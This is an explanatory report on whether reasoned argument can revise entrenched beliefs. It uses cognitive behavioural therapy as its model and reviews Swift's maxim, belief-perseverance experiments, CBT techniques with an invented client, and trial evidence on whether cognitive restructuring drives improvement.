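# Can argument change entrenched beliefs? Cognitive behavioural therapy and persuasion as a model for belief revision

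## What is an entrenched belief, and what would count as arguing someone out of it?

An entrenched belief is one that a person keeps despite evidence that would normally lower their confidence in it. For example, an accountant might still believe she is incompetent after years of good appraisals, or a man might still believe his neighbours spy on him though he has never caught them doing it. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a family of talking therapies that work on thoughts and behaviour, developed around the idea that reasoned argument can change such beliefs. Conventional wisdom is mostly that it can't, a view usually expressed in the maxim that you cannot reason people out of what they were never reasoned into.

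### The maxim and its source

People tend to credit the maxim to Jonathan Swift, the Irish clergyman who wrote *Gulliver's Travels*, and he did write an early version of it. Quote Investigator, a website that traces sayings, identifies the source as his letter of advice to a young clergyman, published in 1721: "Reasoning will never make a Man correct an ill Opinion ..." A 1795 memoir dropped the word "ill", and in 1852 an American farming journal printed something close to the modern wording under Swift's name.

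The lost word matters because Swift was writing specifically about freethinkers, people who rejected Christian doctrine, and he was sure that loose living had made them unbelievers. In the full letter, which appears in *The Prose Works of Jonathan Swift, D.D.*, he tells the young preacher not to waste proofs of Christianity on them. But he adds that if the preacher convinces such a man by appealing to his "own quiet, reputation, health, and advantage", his unbelief "would soon drop off". So Swift thought that talk could dislodge an opinion of this kind if it addressed whatever sustained it. Elsewhere in the letter he says that one plain, convincing reason may influence a hearer, learned or ignorant, for life.

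Later writers took the maxim further than he did, sometimes as grounds for giving up on persuasion. Quote Investigator found the American politician Fisher Ames using it in 1786 to argue that governments work by compelling obedience, not by winning people over with reason. A medical reviewer used it in 1838 to call for laws against quackery, arguing that appeals to the public's judgment were hopeless. George Winfred Hervey objected in an 1853 book on the art of conversation that, by the same logic, medicine could never cure a disease that the patient had not caught from medicine.

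### How a belief began and what holds it up now

What first led a person to hold a belief may differ from what keeps them holding it now. Philosophers discuss this in terms of the basing relation, the relation between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* compares a reason that sustains a belief to a rope that keeps a hanging plant in the air. The rope need not be what got the plant up there. Most people, for example, believe that tigers are native to Asia but have no idea where they learned it. On some accounts, a person can also form a belief for no good reason and only later come to hold it for a good one. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) describes a view that also works as a practical check. On this view, a belief rests on a reason if the person would tend to revise or drop the belief on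 losing that reason.

An argument only has to address what sustains a belief now, not how it began. Suppose a woman decided at seven that she was stupid, because a teacher told her so. Argument can't undo that event. But at forty she may be supporting the belief with other claims, such as that she missed a promotion or that her colleagues seem quicker than she is, which she and someone else can examine.

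Experimental evidence suggests that what first produced a belief can differ from what supports it later, even within an hour. In *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) gave Stanford students case studies of a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter, including each man's answers to a test of risk-taking. Half the students read that the successful man was bold and the unsuccessful one cautious, and the other half read the reverse. In the second of two experiments, with sixty students, the researchers then told two thirds of them that the cases were fictitious. Finally, all the students estimated how often successful and unsuccessful firefighters in general would choose the risky option.

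Among students who never learned that the cases were invented, the average estimates of the "bold" and "cautious" groups lay 111 points apart, on a scale from minus 100 to plus 100. Among those who did learn this, the gap should have closed, but it was still about 54 points. Where the researchers had first asked students to write down why the link might hold, it was 74. (The effect of writing an explanation was statistically reliable across the study's three measures combined, but not on this one alone.) The students understood the correction, but still felt that the link they had studied was the true one. One who had read about the bold hero warned the experimenters that nobody could ever be brought to believe the opposite, even though the other group did believe it.

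Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, had earlier found the same pattern in beliefs about oneself, which are closer to the beliefs therapists work with. Across two experiments, 60 schoolgirls and 144 female undergraduates received false feedback on their skill at an unfamiliar task. Their opinions of their own ability could persist even after the experimenters fully explained that the scores had been fixed in advance.

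These results complicate the maxim in an unexpected way. The firefighter students had been reasoned into their beliefs, on evidence of a sort, yet they kept those beliefs when the evidence was taken away. The beliefs seem to have been supported by then, at least partly, by the students' own explanations, such as that firefighting is dangerous, so boldness must help, or so caution must. Argument can address explanations like these. But the students had formed their beliefs only minutes before, on a subject of no personal importance to them, so we can infer little about how hard it would be to change a conviction someone has held for thirty years.

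The history of a belief can still serve as evidence in an argument about it. *Three ways to change your mind* (Moorey, 2023), a paper on how CBT techniques relate to theories of knowledge, describes therapists and clients working out together how past experience shaped a belief. A client who sees that she learned "I am stupid" from one harsh teacher gains a reason to doubt it.

### What counts as argument

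In this report, believing something means taking it to be true, whether or not one is thinking about it at the moment. Belief comes in degrees, which researchers and therapists often measure with a conviction rating, where people rate how sure they are, usually from 0 to 100. An argument is a set of reasons that bear on whether a belief is true, presented so that the person can examine and reject them. Belief revision is a change in what someone believes, or in how confident they are, in response to reasons or evidence. A fall from 95 to 60 in response to an argument is therefore revision, even though the person still leans towards the old view.

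Something can cause a belief without the person holding the belief in response to it. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga imagines being so rattled by the sight of Sylvia that he drops his tea, scalds his leg, and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia caused the belief but was no part of his reason for it. Similarly, a client may give up a belief because the therapist's voice is soothing, and a tired opponent may concede just to end the discussion. Ru Ye, whose proposal the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, excludes such cases by requiring that a reason produce or sustain the belief *because* the person takes it to support the belief. By the same requirement, a workable definition is that someone has been argued out of a belief when reasons lowered their confidence because they saw that those reasons counted against it.

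Suggestion fails this standard because it works by repetition or a confident manner. Reward and pressure also fail it, because they give a person reasons to want to believe something, or to say they do, without changing the evidence. The writer David McRaney, interviewed on the podcast Clearer Thinking, likewise distinguishes persuasion from coercion and from debates that somebody has to win. A belief that changed to fit a person's behaviour would not have been changed by argument either. Researchers look for this kind of change in a standard experiment on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own views. They get people to do something that contradicts a belief, then measure whether the belief changes to match. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* reports a test of this method on nearly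 4,900 people in 39 laboratories, which raised doubts about how well it measures dissonance.

Changing a belief through new experience is the borderline case of arguing someone out of it. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), describes a patient who thinks that everyone hates her. She and her therapist might agree that she will write down what she expects her boyfriend to say, then ask him that evening whether he hates her. If he says no, his answer is both an experience and evidence against a prediction she based on her belief. Many philosophers accept that perceptions can serve as reasons in this way. By contrast, someone with a fear of dogs might spend an hour a day near a placid labrador until the fear fades, without drawing any conclusion. Grodniewicz (2024), in *Belief revision in psychotherapy*, draws the same boundary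 between methods that aim directly at a belief and exposure, in which a person faces what they fear. A reasonable rule is to count an experience as part of an argument when the person treats it as evidence about whether the belief is true. This is clearest when they said in advance what would count against the belief.

Appeals to usefulness are nearly as awkward. For people with body dysmorphic disorder, who are preoccupied with supposed flaws in their looks, Moorey says that the CBT therapist helps the client test whether avoiding company and staring into mirrors do any good, rather than trying to prove the belief about the body false. That is argument, but against the belief that the habits help. Swift also appealed to usefulness when he cited the freethinker's health and reputation, and this too leaves open whether the original opinion is true.

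### Four kinds of support that are not reasons

The American minister Lyman Beecher, who borrowed the maxim in 1823, said that people adopt their errors "from prejudice, passion, or policy". A slightly longer list will be more useful here.

Emotion and early experience come first because therapists meet them most often. A core belief is a general conviction about oneself, other people or the world, and Grodniewicz gives "I'm incompetent" as a typical one among depressed patients. It may date from a critical parent or a bad year at school. Depression then keeps producing what feels like new evidence. The person is tired, gets little done and concludes that they are lazy, when both may be symptoms of the illness. Argument can challenge the inference from feeling tired to being lazy.

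A wish can help sustain even a frightening belief. A man whose business has failed might become convinced that a former partner is plotting against him. This persecutory belief keeps him awake at night, but it may also spare him the thought that he ran the business badly. In any real case this motive would be a guess, and fear probably explains much of the belief. The philosopher Keith Lehrer invented a case in which a wish stops an argument from persuading someone. A lawyer works through a complicated proof that his client is innocent of the last of eight murders and sees that it is sound. But he so badly wants the killer of all eight to have been found that the proof can't convince him. Only his faith in a reading of the cards is strong enough to convince him. When a wish supports a belief, it may work better to address the conclusion the person is avoiding than the belief itself.

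Group loyalty can also entrench a belief. A woman who believes that the moon landings were staged may have met most of her friends through that conspiracy theory. She could lose them if she changed her mind, and evidence about the moon doesn't reduce that risk. Swift complained of something similar in the politics of his day, where every man "adjusts his principles to those of the party he hath chosen".

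Habit is the least dramatic of the four causes. Consider a man who has opposed rent control since he was a student. He has forgotten his original reasons, as everyone has with the tigers, and has repeated the view so often that he no longer thinks to check it. A political conviction held only out of habit ought to be fairly easy to reopen. Few political convictions are, because loyalty and self-interest usually come to support them too, and most entrenched beliefs of any sort have more than one cause.

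### Four tests of success

The least demanding test of whether argument has worked is whether confidence in the belief falls, normally as measured by a conviction rating. How far it should fall is hard to say. Anderson and colleagues point out that in everyday disputes one can be certain only that a good objection calls for *some* change. A firm standard exists only where all the evidence behind a belief turns out to be worthless. Confidence ought then to return to its level before the person encountered that evidence. A lower rating is also easy to give, and a client may offer one out of politeness.

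The change must also last. A client whose conviction rating falls to 40 during a session but is back at 90 by the weekend has not been argued out of the belief.

A harder requirement is that the change extend to other situations and related beliefs. Grodniewicz describes a client called Tom whose boss raises her voice after a poor pitch to a customer. Tom thinks, "She hates me." This thought rests on an assumption that people who are angry with him probably hate him, which rests on a conviction that most people he knows dislike him. If Tom accepts only that his boss was under stress that day, he will conclude that the next person who gets angry with him hates him too. The firefighter study tested for this kind of wider change on a small scale by also asking students to predict how new trainees would fare and how firefighters would answer new questions.

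Last, the change should show in behaviour. Before the 2016 American election, Slate Star Codex published a case against voting for Donald Trump, and several of his supporters replied in the comments. One called it compelling but was still torn. Another said it had shifted some of his views but not his overall conclusion. These replies show that people can lose confidence in a choice without changing their vote, but not how common this is, because the commenters chose to reply and already read the blog.

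None of the four tests asks whether the new belief is true. A gifted advocate for a falsehood could pass them all.

### Why therapy is the model

In classical CBT, which goes back to Aaron Beck and Albert Ellis, therapist and client examine the client's own belief together. Alexander calls this kind of therapy the one place where he routinely sees anything like purely logical debate. Two people who disagree have both chosen to be there, and they go over the evidence together. Progress takes months and is often partial. The therapist can also be wrong. Very occasionally, Alexander has concluded after weeks that everyone really does hate his patient, and has turned to helping her with social skills. Unlike an opponent in a debate, the client suffers from the belief and has asked for help with it, so she has much to gain by losing the argument. A contented conspiracy theorist or a loyal party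 member has no such incentive. If argument fails with the client, it is therefore unlikely to do better with them, but success with her would not show that it works on them.

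## How does CBT help people argue against their own beliefs?

A CBT therapist mostly teaches the client to look for weak points in her own belief, on paper and in daily life, until she can do it without help. The therapist seldom debates her. What they look for depends on the cognitive model, a theory of how beliefs contribute to distress.

### The cognitive model

The model sorts beliefs into three levels. Automatic thoughts are at the surface; they come to mind unprompted, and the person accepts them without question. Conditional rules, such as "if someone is angry with me, they hate me", are below them, and core beliefs are at the bottom. According to the model, the lower levels produce the higher ones, as when Tom's conviction that most people dislike him led him to take his boss's anger for hatred. The thought came to him without any reasoning that he was aware of. Grodniewicz explains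 that, on the model, such a thought can affect how Tom feels and behaves even if he pays it very little attention.

Therapy works through the chain in reverse. Tom can report what he thought in the meeting, but he and his therapist have to infer the rule and the core belief from thoughts like that one.

Core beliefs are hard to shift partly because they affect what a person notices. Padesky (1994), in *Schema Change Processes in Cognitive Therapy*, gives the example of someone convinced that effort doesn't pay off, who will remember failures more readily than successes. They may overlook contrary evidence, distort it or treat it as an exception. Padesky, an American psychologist who trains CBT therapists, argues that core beliefs help to keep lifelong depression going. She doesn't claim that they caused it in the first place; heredity or a series of bereavements may have done that.

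She also matches the method to the level of belief. A written record can shift an automatic thought within one session, and an experiment is often the best test of a conditional rule. Changing a core belief takes weeks or months of work with other methods.

### One thought on paper

Ruth, an invented client, is an accountant who believes she is incompetent despite years of good appraisals. One Tuesday her finance director sends back her quarterly report with eleven comments. She stays late to rewrite it and sleeps badly. Later that week she and her therapist fill in a thought record, a form on which the client describes one upsetting moment step by step. Theirs is based on a seven-column version that Padesky developed in the late 1970s.

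| Step | What Ruth writes |
|---|---|
| Situation | Tuesday, 4 p.m. The finance director returns my report with eleven comments. |
| Emotion | Shame, 80 out of 100 |
| Automatic thought | "He can see I'm not up to this job." |
| Conviction rating | 90 |
| Evidence for | Two comments were about real errors, and one of those changed a total. He said nothing good about the report. |
| Evidence against | The other nine were about wording and layout. Last month he gave me the department's largest account. Dan's report came back in spring with just as many comments. |
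| Alternative explanation | "I made two mistakes in a forty-page report, and he marks up everybody's drafts." |
| New ratings | Thought 45, shame 40 |

Ruth doesn't have to give up any of the evidence for her thought, since she did make two errors. Her shame isn't on the list of evidence, however strong it was, because she would have felt it whether or not the director thought badly of her. Her new explanation is what Padesky calls a "balanced thought", which, as Moorey explains, allows for some truth in the original. If the evidence had gone entirely against the original, she would have written an "alternative thought" instead. Her rating of 45 means she still thinks it nearly as likely as not that her director has a low opinion of her.

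The form also helps her see that her thought is an interpretation. On Tuesday she thought she was simply observing what the director had concluded. Moorey describes the therapist's task here as turning an apparent fact into a belief, and then the belief into a hypothesis.

### Why the therapist asks instead of telling

Ruth's therapist didn't simply tell her that the director obviously values her. Judith Beck, Aaron Beck's daughter and the president of the Beck Institute, advises against contradicting clients this way in a 2024 article, *Why CBT Therapists Don't Challenge Clients' Cognitions*. The therapist often doesn't know whether a thought is false. A client who thinks "My partner is cheating on me" may be right. Even when the therapist is fairly sure the thought is false, saying so is unlikely to change the client's mind, and the client may conclude that the therapist lacks empathy.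 Beck instead recommends collaborative empiricism, in which therapist and client examine the thought together as something that might be true.

Beck illustrates this with a client she calls Brenda, who thought "No one cares about me" after a weekend without phone calls. Brenda said she believed this a lot, and Beck asked whether they could look at how true it was, from 0 to 100 per cent. When Beck asked whether there might be another reason her daughter hadn't called, Brenda remembered that her daughter had a big project due. Beck mentioned the daughter's regular Sunday visits and the birthday party the daughter had organised a month earlier, and Brenda said that maybe her daughter did care. Brenda also recalled phoning two friends that weekend, but one was away and the other had family visiting. By the end she had decided that the thought wasn't really true, and Beck suggested that she write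 something down for the next time she felt lonely.

Beck's questions argued for a conclusion she favoured. She brought up the visits and the party herself, and she already had good reason to think that Brenda was wrong. But Brenda supplied the deadline and the friends' plans, and Beck conducted the argument so that Brenda could check each step as they went and was free to reject it.

Padesky is uneasy about therapists who have a conclusion in mind. In 1993, when many of her colleagues taught Socratic questioning as a way to change minds, she argued that its purpose should be to guide discovery. *Action, Dialogue & Discovery* (Padesky, 2019) describes the four stages she proposed then and her later revisions. The therapist asks for information and listens closely, including for what is missing. For instance, a client who says she looked weird at a party may not mention that anyone else noticed.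 The therapist then summarises, and finally asks what the client makes of the information and how it fits with her original belief.

Padesky now thinks the summary should be written in the client's exact words. If a client says she had a tough week and the therapist calls it "challenging", the client may wonder whether the therapist thinks she can't cope. Padesky also expects clients to forget even the most important insights within half an hour of leaving unless someone has written them down.

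There is little evidence that asking works better than telling. Padesky cites an experiment in which lay people watched a ten-minute video of therapy for panic disorder. They rated the session as more helpful when the therapist drew information out of the client than when the therapist presented it, but they weren't the ones in treatment. She also cites a study of depression in which therapists' use of Socratic questioning predicted improvement from one early session to the next, even after the researchers allowed for how clients rated their relationship with the therapist. *The art and science behind socratic questioning and guided discovery* (2023), a research review, found no studies of whether Socratic questioning leaves patients better off at the end of therapy.

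### From the thought to the core belief

Ruth's record dealt with one Tuesday. If she has a general conviction that she is incompetent, the next set of comments will probably upset her just as much. Therapists look for such a conviction with the downward arrow. The client writes down an automatic thought and draws an arrow under it, and the therapist asks what it would mean if the thought were true. Feeling Good's *Uncovering Self-Defeating Beliefs (SDBs)* (2017), a guide for therapists, words the question as "Why would it be upsetting to you if this thought were true?" The client writes her answer under the arrow, and the therapist asks again.

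Ruth starts from the thought "He can see I'm not up to this job." The first question is why that would be upsetting, and she answers that it would mean he had noticed how often she has to look things up. The next question is what that would mean, and she answers with a conditional rule: "If I need help or get things wrong, I'm not really able to do the work." The last question is what that would say about her if it were true, and she answers, "That I'm incompetent."

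In *Challenging thought downward arrow procedure*, Neenan and Dryden advise the therapist to accept each answer as temporarily true while working down to the client's core belief, since challenging the answers would keep that belief from emerging. The therapist and client go back and examine the answers only afterwards.

Guilford Press' *Downward Arrow Technique*, a worksheet for clients, instructs them to stop when they reach an all-or-nothing statement about themselves. But almost anyone who keeps answering such questions will eventually say something absolute, whether or not they believed it beforehand. Padesky partly guards against this by asking the client to put the belief in their own words, give an example of how it works in their life, and say whether any memories or images go with it. If Ruth could think of nothing, her therapist should doubt that they had found a core belief. The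 procedure can also be upsetting, so Judith Beck usually avoids it in the first few sessions, as Young and Turner (2023) note in *To (i)B or not to i(B), that is the question*.

### Testing a prediction

"I'm incompetent" is too vague to test directly, but Ruth's rule about needing help implies a prediction she can check. Because of the rule, she never asks her director anything, so she has never seen how he reacts to questions. She and her therapist plan a behavioural experiment.

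She predicts that if she asks him how to treat an unusual lease, he will be irritated and will start giving her easier work. She rates her confidence at 80. They agree beforehand on what would count as irritation (a sigh, or a remark that she ought to know) and that she will keep track of the work he gives her for two weeks. On Thursday she asks. He says he had to look up the same rule last year, and he explains it in a few minutes. Over the next two weeks her work is as difficult as before. She concludes that asking for help did not make him think less of her this time, and her confidence that it would next time falls to 30.

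Her rating of "I'm incompetent", however, has only fallen from 85 to 80, because one good conversation about a lease is not much evidence against such a general belief.

Moorey thinks experiments are often more compelling than discussion because the client experiences the result. They can be very small. For depressed clients who say they have no energy to do anything, Padesky suggests an experiment in the therapist's office. The client rates her energy from 0 to 100, walks over to look at a poster and then out of the window, talks about what she sees, and rates her energy again. If the rating has gone up, she learns that activity can raise her energy. If it hasn't changed, she learns that she can do things with little energy. If it has fallen, she and the therapist look for an explanation, such as brooding or physical weakness.

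This seems useful as therapy, but it is a weak test of whether activity helps, because the therapist is prepared to interpret two of the results hopefully and treats the third as something to explain. Ruth's experiment was stricter, since a sigh from the director would have supported her prediction.

### Homework and the longer work

Ruth did the important part of her experiment at the office, between sessions. Homework of this kind is standard in CBT. Padesky recommends that clients spend a few minutes before leaving a session vividly imagining the task, so that they notice obstacles in advance and decide how to handle them. She co-wrote a workbook, *Mind Over Mood*, with sixty worksheets, and describes most of them as guides to a Socratic dialogue with oneself. A client who has filled in enough thought records can produce the questions as well as the answers. (Whether people find arguments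 more convincing when they build them themselves is a separate question, with its own experiments.)

Some core beliefs barely change, however much contrary evidence the client collects. Padesky attributes this to the client having no other belief to fall back on. Someone who thinks "I am bad" only when depressed, and "I'm OK" the rest of the time, may change within weeks. Someone who has thought she is bad all her life will read the evidence and reply, "Yes, I see this evidence, but I am still bad." With such clients, Padesky spends as much effort building a new belief as weakening the old one.

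One CBT tool is rating on a continuum. A client named Lydia first placed herself at the unlovable end of a line from 100% unlovable to 100% lovable. Her therapist then had her place other people on it, including an uncle who had molested her, and Lydia moved herself to 80% unlovable because she at least didn't mean to harm anyone. Later they used a line that ran only from 0 to 100% lovable, and Lydia moved from 0 to 5. This smaller change meant more to her, because choosing 5 meant granting that she was somewhat lovable. After two months of work on this belief, her weekly ratings were between 10 and 30, and six months later they were between 40 and 60.

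A continuum can also show a client how he judges himself. Peter rated himself 0% normal. His therapist asked what he meant by normal, and he listed having friends, holding a job, being happy most of the time and making the most of life. He rated himself above zero on each of these, yet still felt that he wasn't normal at all. Asked how that could be, he worked out that any problem he noticed erased the good things, and that "the bad things count forever". His mistake was in the rule he used to add up the facts, which never let him score above zero. Once he saw this, he could consider whether the rule was fair.

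The positive data log is slower. Every day the client writes down observations that fit the new belief, however minor. One of Padesky's clients, who was working on "I'm likable", reported that she had found nothing all week, then mentioned that a colleague had invited her to lunch. The therapist suggested she enter it in the log. Clients who object that such things prove nothing can add a confidence rating, e.g. 20%, to each entry. Padesky reports that belief in the new idea typically rises from 0% to 5–10% after four to eight weeks, and to 20–40% in the next month or two. Most clients need to keep the log for at least six months. These figures come from her clinical experience, not from a trial.

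Unlike a thought record, the log is one-sided, because the client doesn't write down observations that favour the old belief. Padesky defends this by arguing that the client already notices those without trying, much as a prejudiced person notices whatever confirms the prejudice. That is reasonable if the old belief is distorted, but the log can't establish that it is.

### Ellis and Beck

Albert Ellis, who developed his therapy before Beck, was willing to tell clients they were wrong. In *My Philosophy of Psychotherapy*, a late essay, he writes that he enjoys his job largely because he spends most of it "talking people out of their irrational beliefs". His method, rational emotive behaviour therapy (REBT), follows a sequence from A to E. When an adversity (A) such as a rejection happens, the person's beliefs (B) about it lead to an emotional consequence (C). A client who thinks the rejection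 is unfortunate feels sad, which Ellis considers healthy, but one who thinks that it is awful, that she can't stand it and that she is a worm becomes depressed. She disputes (D) these irrational beliefs with questions such as "Where is the evidence that I can't stand being refused?" If she persists, she arrives at an effective new philosophy (E), in which rejection is a serious inconvenience that she can live with.

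Ellis and Beck also differ over which belief to tackle first. Young and Turner describe how each therapy would treat an imagined client, John, who avoids giving presentations because he fears that colleagues will see him blush and think him weak. A therapist of Beck's school would help him find out whether they would, perhaps by surveying his colleagues or watching himself on video. An REBT therapist would assume that they would and ask what would be so frightening about it. This might reveal a demand, such as that his colleagues absolutely must see him as capable, which he and the therapist would then dispute on grounds of evidence, logic and usefulness.

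A therapist of Ellis's school would skip the nine comments about layout and ask Ruth how she would be worthless even if the director did think she wasn't up to the job. An answer to this would still help her if she later learned that he did think poorly of her work, whereas the thought record would not. The disadvantage is that "awful" and "worthless" are largely evaluations, and it is hard to say what observation would show them to be mistaken.

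The two schools have grown closer. Both now use Socratic questions and homework, and Beck's also deals with deeper beliefs, though later and more gently than REBT does. Young and Turner report that REBT has proved as effective as other forms of CBT in comparison studies, although there is more research on Beck's version. This suggests that forceful disputation does less harm than Judith Beck's warnings might imply, at least with clients who have agreed to it. Researchers dispute whether either therapy helps *because* beliefs change.

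### Evidence, usefulness and perspective

Moorey groups CBT techniques by the standard the client uses to judge a thought, and calls these standards epistemic styles. In the rational-empiricist style, the client considers whether the thought is logical and fits the evidence, as Ruth did in her thought record. In the pragmatist style, the client considers whether believing the thought helps her. In the constructivist style, she looks at the situation from another perspective, for example by imagining what she would say to a friend.

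Moorey advises the rational-empiricist style for thoughts that are both unrealistic and unhelpful. If a thought is realistic but unhelpful, evidence won't get rid of it, and the pragmatist style is better. Aaron Beck's example was a tightrope walker who thinks he will die if he falls. He is right, but dwelling on it won't help him. Moorey also recommends starting with usefulness when a client holds rigid rules about how things should be, because questioning their truth too early can provoke resistance. Clients with psychosis or a personality disorder may refuse to call a belief irrational but still agree that it hasn't helped them get what they want.

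The constructivist style suits people in real adversity, such as serious illness, who would rightly object that their thoughts aren't distorted. A therapist might ask a depressed client what she would have said about the same situation when she was well. Such questions can work as arguments even though they don't mention evidence. If Ruth would never call a colleague incompetent over two errors in forty pages, she is judging herself by a standard she doesn't otherwise accept.

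Therapists often combine the styles. A therapist treating a mother for obsessive-compulsive disorder, for example, may offer her two theories about her unwanted images of hurting her child: that the images show she is dangerous, or that she worries about hurting the child because the child's safety matters more to her than anything. The therapist and mother then test whether her safety precautions reduce the worry, before gathering evidence on which theory is right.

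Unrealistic beliefs are harder to deal with when they seem to help. Someone with multiple sclerosis may hope for a cure within their lifetime, and that hope may get them out of bed, but they may also spend so long researching cures that their family suffers. Moorey would weigh these benefits and harms with the client instead of insisting on accuracy. This is humane, but it means that CBT doesn't always aim at true beliefs. Whether the beliefs it does target are false is a separate question. Moorey's advice on choosing a style rests on theory and clinical judgment, and he says there is virtually no research on which styles clients prefer.

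### What the method relies on

The philosopher Dutilh Novaes (2023) argues that arguments can change minds, but only under favourable social conditions. CBT therapists work to create such conditions. Moorey treats empathy as a prerequisite for questioning a belief, because the client must feel understood and respected. A client overwhelmed by emotion can't step back from the thought, though in panic disorder the therapist may need to provoke the fear for the discussion to have any effect.

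Therapists ask for consent repeatedly during treatment, not only when the client first books an appointment. For example, Judith Beck asked Brenda's permission before examining one of her thoughts. Agreeing to test a belief, rather than being pushed into it, lets a client treat evidence against the belief as a discovery instead of a defeat to explain away.

The method also takes repetition. Ruth's thought record took only part of one session, but by Padesky's estimates, changing her core belief would take half a year of daily notes. Few people outside therapy would do that because of an argument.

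Finally, the belief must be specific enough to test. Ruth couldn't test "I'm incompetent" until she had said what she expected her director to do. Some fears never become that specific. A man with health anxiety may dread an illness that would only appear in twenty years, and no experiment this month can show that he won't get it. But he and his therapist can test whether checking his body every morning makes him worry less.

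## Does CBT work by changing beliefs?

By the end of her thought record, Ruth was half as sure that her director thought she wasn't up to the job, and half as ashamed. We can't tell from these ratings whether she felt better because she had changed her mind. She would have given the same ratings if an hour with a sympathetic therapist had cheered her up and the thought had then seemed less convincing.

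Three claims are easy to confuse: that CBT relieves symptoms, that it changes beliefs, and that it relieves symptoms *because* it changes beliefs. Few researchers dispute that CBT relieves symptoms. *One year follow-up and mediation in cognitive behavioral therapy* (A-Tjak, Morina and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 60% of people who receive it for depression recover. It is also fairly clear that beliefs change during treatment. In a 2015 meta-analysis of 26 trials, Cristea and colleagues found that depressed people who had received CBT scored moderately lower on measures of dysfunctional thinking than people in control groups, by about half a standard deviation. It is much harder to establish that the change in beliefs causes the relief, and if it doesn't, we can learn little about argument from CBT's success.

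### What the causal claim requires

If CBT works by changing beliefs, then belief change is what treatment researchers call a mediator, a change through which a treatment produces its effect. Beliefs would then have to change before symptoms do. Researchers therefore need to measure both several times during treatment, because they can't tell from ratings at the beginning and end which changed first.

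Studies of whether CBT works by changing beliefs also have to exclude reverse causation. Depression makes people think badly of themselves, so anything that lifts it, including medication, may make those thoughts less convincing. Røssberg, Evensen and colleagues (2021), in *Mechanisms of change and heterogeneous treatment effects*, raise this possibility about the automatic thoughts that CBT targets. Something else, such as trust in the therapist, might also improve both mood and beliefs without either causing the other.

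Finally, a treatment that examines beliefs should change them more than treatments that don't. But Aaron Beck, whom the philosopher Leder quotes in *Know Thyself?*, held that every effective therapy works by changing how patients interpret their experience, whether or not the therapist sets out to do so. If he was right, equal belief change across treatments would not count against the cognitive model, but argument would be only one of several ways to bring that change about.

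Few studies come close to meeting these requirements. In a review summarised by A-Tjak and colleagues, Lemmens and colleagues drew up six criteria for testing a mediator, including random assignment, repeated measurement during treatment and direct manipulation of the mediator. Of 35 studies of therapy for depression, only four met at least five of them. Beliefs are especially hard to manipulate directly, because a therapist can't change one without also talking to the patient, paying attention to her and giving her some hope.

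### Therapy without the argument

Another approach is to remove the argument from CBT and see whether patients still get better. Neil Jacobson and colleagues did this in 1996 with 150 outpatients who had major depression. One group received only behavioural activation, the part of CBT in which therapists help people return to activities that bring pleasure or a sense of achievement. A second group also learned to examine their automatic thoughts, and a third received full CBT, including work on core beliefs.

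The full treatment did no better than either of the reduced ones, at the end of therapy or six months later, even though the same four experienced cognitive therapists delivered all three and favoured the full version. More surprisingly, behavioural activation alone changed negative thinking as much as full CBT did. However, *Efficacy and moderators of cognitive therapy versus behavioural activation*, the protocol for a newer meta-analysis, points out that with about fifty patients per group, the trial could easily have missed a small advantage for the full treatment.

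Dimidjian and colleagues followed this up in 2006 by assigning 241 depressed adults to behavioural activation, cognitive therapy, the antidepressant paroxetine or a placebo pill. Among the more severely depressed, behavioural activation did about as well as the drug, and both did better than cognitive therapy. Among the less severely depressed, the treatments did not differ reliably. The poor result for cognitive therapy may not be typical, because DeRubeis and colleagues had found it as effective as medication in a trial of similar size a year earlier.

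In the largest of these comparisons, the COBRA trial in England, Richards and colleagues (2016) assigned 440 depressed adults to CBT from experienced psychotherapists or to behavioural activation from junior mental health workers with no professional training in psychotherapy. A year later, both groups averaged 8.4 on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. The researchers had decided beforehand to call behavioural activation "non-inferior" if it was less than 1.9 points worse than CBT, and the plausible range for the difference fell within that margin, at about 1.5 points either way. So examining beliefs did not give CBT a large advantage, even with better-trained therapists.

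In their 2007 review of studies of this kind, *Do we need to challenge thoughts in cognitive behavior therapy?*, Longmore and Worrell had already found little evidence that specifically cognitive techniques made CBT more effective, or that changes in belief caused patients to improve. They also considered a third objection to the cognitive model, that patients improve rapidly before the cognitive work has begun, but judged the evidence for it weak.

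Stefan Hofmann, a psychologist who studies anxiety disorders, replied in 2008 that they had confused a technique with a mechanism. Behavioural methods can change beliefs too. Suppose a depressed man is sure he will hate swimming, but he goes because it's on his schedule and enjoys it a little. Nobody has questioned his belief, but he now has evidence against it. So a therapy can still change beliefs after the discussion of thoughts is removed, and Jacobson's own measures of negative thinking support Hofmann on this point. Hofmann also cited newer studies of anxiety, which tested mediation directly and gave more support to the cognitive model.

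However, his defence weakens the case for persuasion. If a trip to the swimming pool can change a belief as much as an hour of Socratic questioning, beliefs may still be central to recovery, but argument is only one way to change them.

### What restructuring adds

None of these trials isolated cognitive restructuring, the part of CBT in which patients examine their beliefs against evidence. A component network meta-analysis can estimate what each technique adds by using a statistical model to compare trials of different packages, some with restructuring and some without. Furukawa and colleagues (2021) applied this method to 76 trials of internet-based CBT for depression. Behavioural activation seemed to lower depression by an extra 1.8 points on the PHQ-9, but they found no strong evidence that restructuring helped. These estimates are indirect, because packages that include restructuring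 may differ from the others in many ways.

The same group then ran a much more direct test, the RESiLIENT trial, which they report in *Cognitive behavioral therapy skills via a smartphone app for subthreshold depression* (2025). They randomly assigned 3,936 adults with mild depressive symptoms to one of twelve groups. Nine groups learned one or two CBT skills from an app, and three served as different kinds of control. Participants started with an average PHQ-9 score of about 8. These are the results for the six groups that matter most here:

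| Group | Average fall in PHQ-9 score by week 6 |
|---|---|
| Waiting for treatment | 1.25 |
| General health information | 1.83 |
| Weekly mood questionnaire and encouraging emails | 2.46 |
| Cognitive restructuring | 3.08 |
| Behavioural activation | 3.46 |
| Restructuring and behavioural activation | 3.44 |

Restructuring worked, but its own effect was small. People who learned it improved by about 0.6 points more than people who just filled in a weekly questionnaire and received encouragement, a difference of 0.18 standard deviations (plausible range 0.04 to 0.32). For people who were already learning behavioural activation, it added no benefit by week six.

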